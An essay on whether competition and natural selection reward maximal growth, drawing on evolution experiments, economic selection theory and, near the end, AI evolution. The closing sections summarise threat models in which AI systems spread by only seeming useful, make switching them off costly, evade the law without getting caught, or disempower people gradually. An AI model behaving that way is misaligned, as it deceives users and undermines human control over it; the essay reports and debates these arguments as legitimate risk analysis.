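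Let x be the share of cooperators, and suppose individuals meet at random. A cooperator leaves 3x offspring on average and a defector leaves 1 + 4x, which is always more. So defectors spread until they are the whole population. The mean number of offspring is 1 + 3x − x², which falls from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when nobody does.

Fisher's theorem still applies to this population in the sense he intended. With equal numbers of each type, cooperators average 1.5 offspring and defectors 3, so the mean is 2.25. After one generation, defectors make up two-thirds of the population. If each type's fitness had stayed the same, the mean would have risen by 0.25 to 2.5, and this gain equals the variance in fitness divided by the original mean. But everyone now meets more defectors, which brings the mean down to about 1.89.

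Frank, following Fisher, credits the gain of 0.25 to natural selection and the loss of 0.61 to a worse environment. Birch objects that selection also caused the loss, because it filled the environment with defectors. He seems right about causes, though Frank's division is a legitimate way to account for the change, and Frank acknowledges that the environmental part includes selection's effects on the environment. Either way, someone who wants to know whether the population will grow needs the total change.

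Viruses can face the same dilemma. When several viruses infect one cell, they share the proteins they make, so a virus can make less than its share and use what the others produce. Paul Turner and Lin Chao reported in *Prisoner's dilemma in an RNA virus* (1999) that a type that does this had evolved in the laboratory from the virus phi-6. When rare, it left almost twice as many descendants as its cooperative ancestor. Once it had taken over, its fitness was only 83% of the ancestor's fitness in a population of ancestors.

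### Fast growth and efficient growth

Microbes that eat quickly often waste food. A yeast cell gets about 2 molecules of ATP, its fuel, from each molecule of glucose it ferments. With oxygen, it can get many times more ATP from the same glucose by respiration, but often more slowly. Biologists call this a trade-off between growth rate and yield, the amount of new growth per unit of food.

Whether selection favours fast growth or high yield depends on which cells get the food that an efficient cell leaves uneaten. A flask might contain enough sugar for a million cells of a fast strain or three million of a slow, efficient one. The fast strain doubles every hour and the slow one every two hours. If the flask starts with one cell of each, the sugar runs out after about 20 hours, when there are roughly a million fast cells and a thousand slow ones. Selection has favoured the fast strain, but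 the flask holds only about a third as many cells as the slow strain would have produced alone.

If each founding cell is instead put in its own droplet with the same amount of sugar, the fast cells' droplets will hold a million cells each when the sugar runs out, and the slow cells' droplets three million. If half of the founders were slow, three-quarters of all the cells will then be slow. Herwig Bachmann and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies* (2013). They grew the milk bacterium *Lactococcus lactis* in tiny water droplets suspended in oil, and strains evolved that grew more slowly but produced more cells.

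Speed and efficiency don't always conflict. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli*, growth rate and yield both rose over thousands of generations, presumably because the ancestor was far from the best possible at either.

Bacteria also grow much more slowly in the wild than in the laboratory. *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes in a rich broth, but *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild* (Beth Gibson and colleagues, 2018) estimates its average doubling time in nature at about 15 hours. Much of the difference may be due to a lack of food, so it doesn't prove that selection has favoured slow growth. The ocean bacteria SAR11 are a better example of such selection. They are among the most numerous organisms on Earth, yet the first strains grown in the laboratory took about two days to divide, and extra nutrients did not speed them up. Their small cells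 and unusually small genomes suit them to water with very little food, where a bacterium adapted to plentiful food would do badly.

### Good years and bad years

In the two-type calculation, the type with the higher average growth fell behind once its growth varied enough from year to year. When growth varies like this, the right measure is the geometric mean, which for two years is the square root of the product of the two years' growth factors.

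In a hypothetical desert plant, each seed produces five new seeds if it germinates in a wet year and none if it germinates in a dry one. Seeds that stay in the ground survive until the next year, and wet and dry years are equally common. If all the seeds germinate at once, the plant multiplies by an average of 2.5 a year, but the first dry year wipes it out. If only half germinate, it multiplies by 3 in a wet year and by 0.5 in a dry one. The average is lower, at 1.75, but the geometric mean is √1.5, or about 1.22, so the plant spreads.

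The best fraction to germinate is three-eighths, which gives a long-run growth of 25% a year. Biologists call this strategy bet-hedging, and gamblers use the same calculation, which they call Kelly betting. In *Bet hedging in a guild of desert annuals*, Lawrence Venable (2007) found that, as expected, the wild Sonoran Desert species whose success varied most from year to year kept more of their seeds dormant.

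Bad luck has this effect only when it hits a whole lineage at the same time. If a drought killed half of the seedlings at random every year, the losses would average out and germinating immediately would be the better strategy. Harris's measure of a lineage's long-run success therefore takes the ordinary average within each generation and the geometric mean across generations.

### Evolution to extinction

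Selection can favour a trait until the population carrying it goes extinct, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. Halving all the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma produces this result. Defectors still always do better than cooperators, but a population of only cooperators now multiplies by 1.5 each generation and a population of only defectors by 0.5. Once cooperators fall below about 38% of a mixed population, it starts to shrink, and the defectors' share keeps growing.

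Natural selection can favour mutants that drive their own population to extinction. Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer (2003) reported examples in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*. When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starves, its cells gather into mounds, where some of them turn into tough spores. Certain mutants, called cheaters, form more than their share of the spores in a mixed group but few on their own. The researchers put mixtures of cheaters and normal bacteria through repeated cycles of starvation and growth. Some cheaters persisted without doing much harm, and others died out while the normal bacteria survived. In some mixtures, the cheaters became so common that the whole population died out.

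Such outcomes are probably uncommon, because when a population shrinks, the survivors usually have more food each and growth picks up again. Evolutionary suicide requires a harm that doesn't ease as numbers fall. The *Myxococcus* cheaters meet this condition because they can't make spores without enough normal cells.

### Relative success

A defender of the convergence claim can reply that the winners in all these contests still left more descendants than their rivals. This reply works for the viruses on a mutagen and the desert plants. The robust virus and the cautious plant do grow fastest if growth is measured over many generations of a whole lineage rather than for single individuals in a good year, so these cases only require the claim to use a better measure of growth.

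It doesn't work as well for the prisoner's dilemma or the shared flask, where the winners gained share while making the total smaller. Measuring their growth another way won't restore the total. Birch says that selection may still reach a Nash equilibrium in such cases, a state in which each organism does as well as it can given what the others do. Mean fitness is rarely at its highest in such a state and is sometimes at its lowest.

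Even a Nash equilibrium isn't guaranteed. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before it reaches a final one. The details of the population's genetics determine the temporary stops. Birch accepts that the final stop may be a Nash equilibrium but points out that the population gets there only if its environment stays the same for long enough and its genes can change in the necessary ways. Biologists have to check both conditions case by case.

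Competition between groups can sometimes restore growth. The droplets in Bachmann's experiment favoured efficient bacteria because each droplet acted as a separate group, and the groups with the highest yield contributed most to the next round. This works only if there are many groups, they stay fairly separate, and successful groups replace the others faster than wasteful or selfish types spread within groups. It cannot work in a single population that fills its whole world, because there is no other group to replace it.

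These results weaken Verdon's hopes more than Alexander's fears. Verdon expects competition to make civilisation as a whole grow, so it counts against him if the winners shrink the total. Alexander's fears require only that competitors gain by seeking an edge over one another, whether or not the total grows.

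## Does selection for growth produce more capable and more similar systems?

Verdon hopes for civilisations that are smarter as well as larger, so he needs fast growth and intelligence to go together. Like everyone who accepts the convergence claim, he also needs different histories to lead to the same result. In the laboratory, selection for growth can remove abilities. Populations with different histories tend to reach similar growth rates, but their abilities can differ.

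### Faster copying with fewer genes

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. An enzyme called replicase copies its RNA genes. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) asked what would happen to this RNA if it only had to multiply as fast as possible. They put it in a test tube with replicase and the raw materials for RNA. After 20 minutes, they moved a small sample to a fresh tube of the same ingredients. They repeated this 74 times, cutting the time in each tube in stages to 5 minutes, so that the molecules that were copied fastest were the most likely to reach the next tube.

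After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced infectious RNA. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83% of its length and was multiplying 15 times as fast as the original. Its shorter length accounts for a factor of about six, since each copy needed only 17% as much material. The remaining factor of 2.6 came from faster assembly, and Mills and colleagues inferred that the RNA had also come to work better with the replicase. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost all its original genes but kept the sequence that replicase recognises.

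This RNA could not have reproduced on its own outside the test tube. A virus needs genes for its coat and for part of its replicase, but the experimenters supplied the replicase, so these genes only slowed copying. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the molecules were therefore not really self-replicating. This makes the experiment a poor model of how life began, but a good illustration of how little ability growth requires when the environment provides the rest. Parasites show the same thing in nature. *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium that lives on human cells, has about 500 genes, while *E. coli* has more than 4,000.

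Selection for fast copying can also add an ability if the environment requires one. When Spiegelman's group repeated the experiment with a little ethidium bromide, which hinders copying, the RNA acquired three mutations within 25 transfers and became more resistant to the chemical.

### Programs that copy themselves

Spiegelman's RNA came from a virus that was already good at multiplying. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started from random computer code. They typically used 131,072 strings of 64 bytes each, in a language where only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions, such as "add one" or "copy this byte". The computer repeatedly picked two strings at random, joined them, ran the result as a program and split it back into two strings. The program could overwrite either string as it ran. The researchers did not score the programs or remove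 the bad ones.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves over their partners took over within about 16,000 rounds. This happened about as often when the researchers switched off random mutation. Even when they added one working copier to a fresh set of random strings, a takeover followed within 128 rounds only 22% of the time, partly because other programs can overwrite a lone copier before it spreads.

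Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other. In *BFF*, a follow-up with two of the same authors, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) revised this conclusion using a test that detects a copier before it spreads. Interacting programs produced their first copier after an average of 5 million programs tested. Drawing strings at random took 29 million, but drawing strings in which about half the bytes were instructions took 450,000. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find copiers, although a copier can't take over without it. The takeover still supports the selection route, since it happened without any goal or measure of success.

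Selection sometimes produced better copiers. In simulations of the Z80, a real microprocessor, the first successful programs copied themselves in a roundabout way, and programs that used the chip's built-in instructions for copying blocks of memory later displaced them. But in simulations of the similar 8080 chip, the winning programs always seemed to be the same two bytes repeated. In Coreworld, an older simulation that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe, copiers only two instructions long often took over, while a more complex copier that researchers had planted died out.

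Other abilities can evolve if they help programs multiply. In a simulation called Avida, programs get extra running time for doing logical operations. Richard Lenski and colleagues reported in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) that 23 of 50 populations evolved the hardest operation when easier ones also gave programs extra time. When only the hardest operation gave extra time, none of 50 populations evolved it.

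Copiers also never arose in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. When the researchers inserted one, it spread quickly. But the shortest copier they managed to write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language, which is probably too long to arise by chance. A state dominated by copiers may be stable but practically unreachable from a random start.

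### Complexity in the history of life

In a 1994 article in Scientific American, the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that life could begin with something like bacteria and come to include whales and people even if evolution did not favour complexity. He reasoned that life had to begin close to the least complexity a living thing can have, which he called the "left wall". Since lineages could move away from the wall but not through it, the most complex organisms would become more complex over time.

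Suppose each lineage moves one step up or down in complexity at random, except that a lineage at the minimum stays there instead of moving down. After 100 moves, the average lineage is about 7.5 steps above the minimum, and after 10,000 moves about 79. The minimum remains the most common level, but only by a small margin. Bacteria outnumber complex organisms by far more than this model would produce, so simplicity probably has its own advantages.

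Gould (2001), in *The Pattern of Life's History*, adds that much of evolution reduces complexity. If he is right, lineages well above the minimum possible complexity should become simpler about as often as they become more complex. The palaeontologist Daniel McShea tested this in 1993 by comparing the backbones of mammals with those of their ancestors and found no general tendency towards greater complexity.

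Natural selection can build eyes in some lineages and remove them in others, such as cave fish, without producing any overall trend toward complexity. *The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity*, a critical essay, instead takes Gould to mean that organisms wander into complexity without selection, which would be hard to believe of an eye.

Gould's claim that bacteria dominate is true by number but not by weight. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018) that plants contain about 80% of the carbon in living things and bacteria about 13%. Trees are complex, but they have no brains and grow far more slowly than bacteria. So the organisms that make up most of the biomass are neither the fastest-growing nor the most intelligent.

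The best case for the inevitability of intelligence comes from Simon Conway Morris, a British palaeontologist. Palaeontologia Electronica's *Life's Solution* recounts that Gould had used Conway Morris's work on the Burgess Shale fossils to argue that life's history could easily have gone differently. Conway Morris came to the opposite view because unrelated species so often evolve the same features. He considers intelligence and tool-making inevitable once life emerges, according to the University of Cambridge's *Map of life predicts ET*. The University of Edinburgh's *Life's Solution* (2024), a summary of one of his lectures, gives as examples the enzyme carbonic anhydrase, which evolved at least five times, and the societies of sperm whales and elephants, which closely resemble each other.

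These cases show that evolution can produce the same solution repeatedly. They don't show that intelligence is likely from any starting point, because the animals that evolved it separately all inherited nerve cells. They also don't show that intelligence leads to fast growth. Elephants, for example, are intelligent but are pregnant for almost two years. Humans are the strongest evidence that intelligence can help a species multiply, since people and their livestock now outweigh all wild mammals by more than 20 to 1. But only one species has done this, and only recently, so it's hard to say how likely it was.

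### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor, partly to find out how repeatable evolution is. Every day his team moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask with a little glucose. At intervals the team also freezes samples, which it can later revive to rerun evolution from that point. Lenski reports in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* that the populations had reached 75,000 generations.

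Fitness rose in all twelve populations along a similar curve, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. After 50,000 generations, the bacteria grew about 70% faster than their ancestor when the two competed. Since all the populations had the same ancestor, their similarity is little evidence that populations with different starting points would converge. Michael Travisano, Lenski and colleagues tested this in *Experimental tests of the roles of adaptation, chance, and history in evolution* (1995). Populations with different histories reached similar fitness in a shared environment, but their cell size, which mattered less to fitness, depended more on their history.

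The flasks also contain plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't live on when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to live on it and grew several times larger. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) notes that no other population had evolved this ability after 30 years of the experiment, and that the reason was unclear.

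One possible explanation was an extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time. The other was an ordinary mutation that worked only in cells with certain earlier mutations. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, revived frozen bacteria from many points in the population's history and let them evolve again. None of 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor gained the ability. Bacteria from later generations gained it significantly more often than those from earlier ones, and National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* reports the same pattern in all three sets of replays. Blount and colleagues concluded that, by generation 20,000, some mutation had made the ability more likely to evolve.

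*Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that the order of mutations matters only if their effects depend on one another. When a mutation helps only in combination with earlier ones, a population without those can't benefit from it, so its history affects how it can adapt.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute how much this case shows about contingency. Their group had earlier obtained citrate-eating *E. coli* in about 100 generations or fewer by selecting for it directly, so the ability isn't inherently hard to evolve. But the glucose in Lenski's flasks gave the bacteria another way to grow, and eleven populations improved at using it without ever evolving the ability to use the citrate, a larger food supply. Selection for growth had brought all twelve populations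 to similar growth rates on glucose, but an accident of history determined which one became several times larger.

The new type did not simply take over, either. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, found that citrate use increased the number of foods in the environment from one to at least five, because the bacteria released substances that others could eat. Two lineages coexisted for thousands of generations, although one eventually died out.

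### The proposed law of increasing functional information

In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) propose that a general law nevertheless pushes both living and non-living systems towards greater ability. One of their examples is minerals, which began as about 20 kinds in the dust of old stars and now number more than 5,900 on Earth.

The quantity that rises, on their account, is functional information. It measures how rare it is for an arrangement of a system's parts to perform some function at least as well as a given standard:

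functional information = −log₂(fraction of possible arrangements that meet the standard)

A strand of RNA ten units long, built from four kinds of unit, has 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. If 1,024 of them speed up a certain reaction at least tenfold, that is 1 in 1,024 sequences, and the functional information is 10 bits. If only one sequence speeds it up a hundredfold, that sequence has 20 bits, the maximum for a strand of this length. If every sequence meets a standard, the functional information is zero bits.

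Wong and colleagues propose a law that a system's functional information will increase if many different arrangements of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. Their definition of selection includes the survival of stable objects such as crystals, the survival of processes that keep themselves going, and a pressure to generate novelty.

Calculating the quantity requires knowing how well every possible arrangement performs. A strand of RNA 100 units long has more possible sequences than the Earth has atoms, and Wong and colleagues concede that the calculation isn't feasible for most complex systems. They suggest a test on Saturn's moon Titan, where selection might favour graphene, a form of carbon, because it stores hydrogen that could help replenish the methane in the atmosphere. A NASA mission could look for graphene there, but if it found none, defenders of the law could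 say that selection on Titan was too weak.

A more basic problem is that the law is close to true by definition. Selecting for a function means keeping the arrangements that perform it better, and a higher standard is never easier to meet than a lower one. Like the Price equation, the law describes what selection does but doesn't predict what it will select for. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases* adopts the idea of selection for function but warns that the word "function" can mislead.

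Even if the law is correct, it offers little support for the idea that growth produces intelligence. Functional information is defined only for a chosen function, so it can rise for one function while other abilities disappear. Wong and colleagues accept that fast replication can favour smaller genomes. Spiegelman's RNA became better at getting copied but lost the ability to infect. The law doesn't require growth either, since a crystal that persists without growing counts as a success.

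## Does competition between firms and states reward growth above everything else?

Economists have their own version of the selection argument, which grew out of a dispute about whether firms maximise profit. Critics doubted that managers had the information to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, answered that economists could make predictions without settling the dispute. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they had picked at random, when only one road had any petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where cars will still be moving the next day, even though no driver planned ahead. In the same way, firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended.

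Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion than Alchian in 1953. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) recounts his view that natural selection entitled economists to treat firms as profit maximisers, because firms that behaved otherwise would lose resources. Alchian had claimed only that a firm needs positive profits, which it gets by doing better than its actual competitors, who may all be mediocre. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation now claim Alchian's article as their own.

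### Profit and survival

A profitable firm takes over a market only if it expands. If it earns 20% a year on its capital and pays all of it to its owners, it stays the same size, while a rival that earns 8% and reinvests everything doubles in nine years. The economist Sidney Winter, later working with Richard Nelson, therefore modelled selection as the growth of firms that reinvest their earnings. In their model, profit maximisers grow fastest and come to dominate. But Nelson and Winter held prices fixed and gave every firm the same technology, and they recognised that the most profitable way of doing business may change with market conditions. When Blume and Easley let prices respond in a 2002 model, they found that the economy need not settle down and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

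Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that, when profits are uncertain, firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely go bankrupt in the end. Such firms pay out everything above some level of reserves, and a long enough run of losses can use up any fixed reserve. Suppose a firm gains £1 million each year with a probability of 60% and otherwise loses £1 million. If its owners keep £5 million in reserve and pay themselves the rest, it lasts about 74 years on average. If they let all the profits build up, it has an 87% chance of never failing. The owners must limit their payouts to give the firm a chance of lasting forever, but they don't have to make it grow as fast as possible. The average gain is £200,000 a year, and any steady payout below that leaves the firm some chance of never failing.

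Selection can even preserve behaviour that is never the best available. Dekel and Scotchmer's *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) adds a fourth strategy, D, to rock-paper-scissors. The winner of a round leaves 2.35 offspring, the loser none, and players who tie leave 1 each. D leaves 1.1 against any of the other three and none against itself, while the others leave 0.1 against D. Whatever the mix of strategies in the population, at least one of rock, paper and scissors would do better than D. But from almost any starting point, D never dies out. The shares of the other three rise and fall in ever wider cycles. When nearly everyone plays rock, the average number of offspring is close to 1, so D's 1.1 is above average, and although paper would leave far more, hardly anyone is playing it.

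Dekel and Scotchmer also tried players who choose the best reply to the population's moves in the previous round. These optimisers all switch to the same move at once, tie with one another, and end up sharing the population equally with D. Something similar may happen when businesses all rush into last year's most profitable product, while a firm that keeps making an inferior one survives. The first result, though, requires separate generations and offspring that inherit a single fixed move. If offspring can inherit a habit of mixing moves at random, D dies out.

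### Kelly's rule

A gambler can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on an event that happens 60% of the time. Staking everything each time maximizes expected wealth, which grows by 20% a round and reaches 6.2 times the original sum after ten rounds. But by then the gambler has a 99.4% chance of having nothing and a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times the original sum, and anyone who keeps betting this way eventually loses everything.

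In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, proposed maximising the expected logarithm of wealth instead, which is the gambler's equivalent of geometric mean fitness. For a gambler who stakes a fraction f of his wealth, the long-run growth rate is

growth per round = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

The expected log growth rate is highest, at about 0.020 per round, when the gambler bets 20% of his wealth each round (f = 20%). His wealth then doubles roughly every 34 rounds. If he bets 40%, the rate is slightly negative, so his wealth tends to shrink even though its expected value rises by 8% a round.

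Kelly's odds were fixed, but in a financial market the odds depend on how everyone else invests. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that the investor whose share of total wealth has the highest expected logarithmic growth still ends up owning everything. An investor can be sure of this by saving at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else and spreading investments according to the true probabilities. Rational investors with other aims, such as a safer portfolio, can lose out to people who follow irrational rules. Norman finds that if investors value every doubling of consumption equally, and certain other conditions hold, their shares of consumption follow replicator dynamics, the standard equation for how types gain and lose share in a population.

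### Which investors survive

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied investors who choose for themselves how much to save. In complete markets, where people can trade in advance on every possible outcome, they found that only patience and beliefs determine who survives. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine the two into a survival index:

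survival index = ln(discount factor) − Σ p ln(p/q)

The discount factor is the weight an investor gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's. The sum runs over the possible outcomes, where p is an outcome's true probability and q is the probability the investor gives it. It is zero if the investor's probabilities are correct and grows with the size of the error. An investor whose index is below the highest eventually consumes almost nothing.

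Imagine two investors, Ann and Ben, who bet every year on an event that happens 60% of the time. Ann knows the true probability, while Ben believes it is 70%, an error of about 0.023. If they are equally patient, Ben's wealth shrinks relative to Ann's by about 2.3% a year, and after a century he typically has a tenth as much as she does. But suppose Ann consumes 6% of her wealth each year and Ben only 3%. For investors who value every doubling of consumption equally, this corresponds to discount factors of 0.94 and 0.97. Ann's index is then −0.062 and Ben's is −0.053, so Ben wins despite his error. If they start equally rich, Ann's share falls to 1% after about 520 years. The market price is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, so it moves from 65% towards Ben's 70%.

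This is probably the closest economics comes to a proof of the convergence claim. But Ann didn't make a mistake by consuming early, since that was what she wanted.

The result can also fail when markets are incomplete, as all real markets are, Blume and Easley (2008) explain in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*. Over-optimistic investors may push up the price of an asset so far that better-informed investors sensibly save less and spend more now. The optimists then save more than the better-informed investors and take over the market, even if everyone is equally patient. The proof also assumes a ceiling on the economy's total resources, like the limit on funds in Hardin's bank. If the total grows fast enough, survival also depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption, and an investor with a lower index can end up with nearly everything. The theorem is therefore least reliable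 for the fast-growing economies that most interest people who accept the convergence claim.

Governments also help decide which markets exist. Complete markets let people with mistaken beliefs bet themselves into poverty. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a measure of welfare that can favour borrowing limits or transaction costs for this reason.

### Owners who consume

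Actual economies are far from maximising growth. According to the World Bank, investment accounts for about a quarter of the world's output, and households and governments consume most of the rest. Some of that consumption keeps workers healthy and skilled, but a good deal of it is for pleasure.

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, tried to get closer to the extreme. He left about £600,000 to accumulate untouched until every son, grandson and great-grandson living at his death had died. At 5% a year, the money would have grown almost eighteenfold by the time the last of them died in 1856. The plan alarmed Parliament, which in 1800 passed a law limiting how long anyone could let a fortune accumulate this way. The law didn't apply to Thellusson's own trust, but lawsuits and expenses used up most of the growth, and his heirs received little more than the original sum.

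### Races that sacrifice other values

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander illustrates the race to sacrifice other values with a thousand fish farms that share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, they all earn $700. A farmer who switches his filter off earns $999, while the others earn $699. More farmers follow him, since each gains $299 by doing the same. When 700 filters are off, the farmers who still run theirs earn nothing and soon go out of business. In the end nobody runs a filter and nobody makes any money.

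Alexander accepts that such races have so far left most human values intact, and offers four reasons. People sometimes have resources to spare, so they can do things that don't help them compete. The human body sets limits, since even the cruellest master has to let his slaves eat and sleep. Businesses have to please customers and attract workers. Finally, people can coordinate, for instance by having a government require pollution filters. He expects technology to weaken the first three, because machines don't need sleep and an employer with machines may not need workers.

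Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on rationality and AI, replied in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) that the argument describes perfect competition, which is rare. Alexander's fish farms are identical and sell identical fish. Most real firms have some protection from rivals, such as a good location, a patent or loyal customers, and can spend part of the profit this brings on things other than competing.

The history of working hours supports him. In Germany they fell from about 3,280 a year in 1870 to about 1,350 in 2017, according to figures collected by the economists Michael Huberman and Chris Minns and later extended by others. If competition always forced firms to give up whatever didn't help them compete, hours should have stayed as long as workers could bear. Instead, laws and trade unions limited the working day, and as workers grew richer they wanted more leisure, so employers had to offer it.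 Competition between governments doesn't always weaken regulation either. The political scientist David Vogel showed in *Trading Up* (1995) that strict rules in a large market can spread, as when carmakers that wanted to sell in California met its emission standards and other states then adopted them.

These examples show that competition between firms can continue for over a century while workers gain free time. They don't refute Alexander, who expects the danger to come when machines replace people.

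### Old firms and small states

Many firms survive for centuries without growing much. In 2008 the Bank of Korea counted 5,586 companies more than 200 years old in 41 countries, over half of them in Japan. Most very old companies are small. Kongō Gumi, a Japanese temple builder, was in business from 578 until 2006, when debts from property investments in the 1980s forced it to sell itself to a larger company.

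Such firms may have been lucky. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses his lead. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years, and if their heirs continue the game, about a dozen are still playing after a thousand. A firm's long survival therefore does not show that its strategy was good or that staying small is safe, unless one knows how many similar firms failed. It does show that a firm can last a very long time without maximising growth.

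Competition between states before the twentieth century looks more like ruthless selection. The sociologist Charles Tilly estimated that Europe had some 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. States that could raise more taxes and bigger armies absorbed many of the others. But some states survived because their neighbours had little to gain from taking them. San Marino has had the same borders since 1463, and turned down Napoleon's offer of more land in 1797.

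The pressure on states has also eased. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that the violent elimination of states became very rare after 1945, which she attributed largely to a norm against conquest. The United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193, mainly because empires broke up. States still compete for security, but the world spent only about 2.5% of its output on armed forces in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A state with secure borders can afford to spend its wealth on pensions. None of this settles whether agreements and norms can hold back competition permanently.

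### Institutions that no longer need people

Alexander's third reason, that businesses need customers and workers, is the subject of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work. If AI can do that work more cheaply, firms that keep human staff lose business to firms that don't. Wages then shrink, so people have less to spend and firms have less reason to make what people want. States collect more of their revenue from automated firms and need fewer officials and soldiers, so they can more easily ignore their citizens. Rich automated firms lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-made media weaken people's ability to object. Every step can be a sensible response to competition, so all this can happen without any AI rebelling.

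Oil states are a partial test, since they too can fund themselves without taxing most people's work. Many are autocracies, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a government no longer depends on its taxpayers. It is weaker evidence about AI, however, because Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and its army.

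In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economist Noah Smith disputes the premise that AI will make human work worthless. He argues that computing power is limited, so people will use it where it is most productive and leave other work to humans, even if AI could do that work better. This is comparative advantage: a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him. The principle ensures that there is work worth doing, but not that it pays a living wage. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for ten cents, no employer will pay that person more than about ten cents for it. Smith's case for high pay therefore depends on computing power staying scarce, as he acknowledges.

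People could also live off property instead of wages, as many retired people do now, if they own the automated firms and the law protects their ownership. Their share of total wealth may still fall, as Ann's did, if other owners consume less, or if some firms have no human owners and reinvest everything. Even then, they could grow richer, like the slower type in the two-type calculation. The danger is greater for things in limited supply, such as land and energy, because automated firms that can use them more profitably may outbid people.

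## Would AI systems that design their successors evolve towards maximal growth?

An automated firm that outbids people for land or energy still runs on software that people chose. If AI systems take over the design of their own successors, that software could change much faster than any firm or species, and people might have less control over how it changes. Whether it would evolve towards growth depends mostly on what determines how many copies are made of each system.

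### Hendrycks's selfish machines

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet the three conditions for natural selection almost automatically. They will vary, because armies, companies and households want different things from them. Later systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers adapt old models, imitate their competitors and reuse training data even when they train a model from scratch. And some systems will spread further than others, because more people adopt them.

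He expects the systems that spread most to have traits nobody asked for. An AI that only seems useful can attract users as well as one that really is. People will also keep an AI longer if switching it off would disrupt their work, whether or not it wants to survive. If some companies tell their AIs never to break the law and others tell theirs not to get caught, he expects the second group to do better, because they have more options.

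Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help an AI spread at people's expense, whatever it intends. This definition is broad enough to include the pocket calculator. An AI that takes over someone's job often counts as selfish, and so, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, does one that helps people build a more intelligent successor that they understand less well. Evidence that AI is becoming selfish in this sense is therefore only weak evidence that it will seek power.

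### Domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that AI meets the three conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient by killing the aggressive ones or not letting them breed. Selection favours selfishness in the wild because nobody chooses which animals reproduce, but under domestication, which Boudry and Friederich define as human control over reproduction, it favours whatever traits the breeder wants.

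AI is still domesticated in this sense, since people decide which models to build, release and withdraw. For example, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could similarly breed AI to kill.

Competition might force developers to breed AI systems for the wrong traits. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying and nuclear power both became safer while companies competed. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed the airline's poor security and helped bankrupt it. But passengers die in crashes, so they have a strong reason to avoid dangerous airlines. The buyer of an AI system may not suffer when it harms strangers, in which case competition won't make it safer without regulation. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate,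 because it can fail in many ways and engineers understand it poorly.

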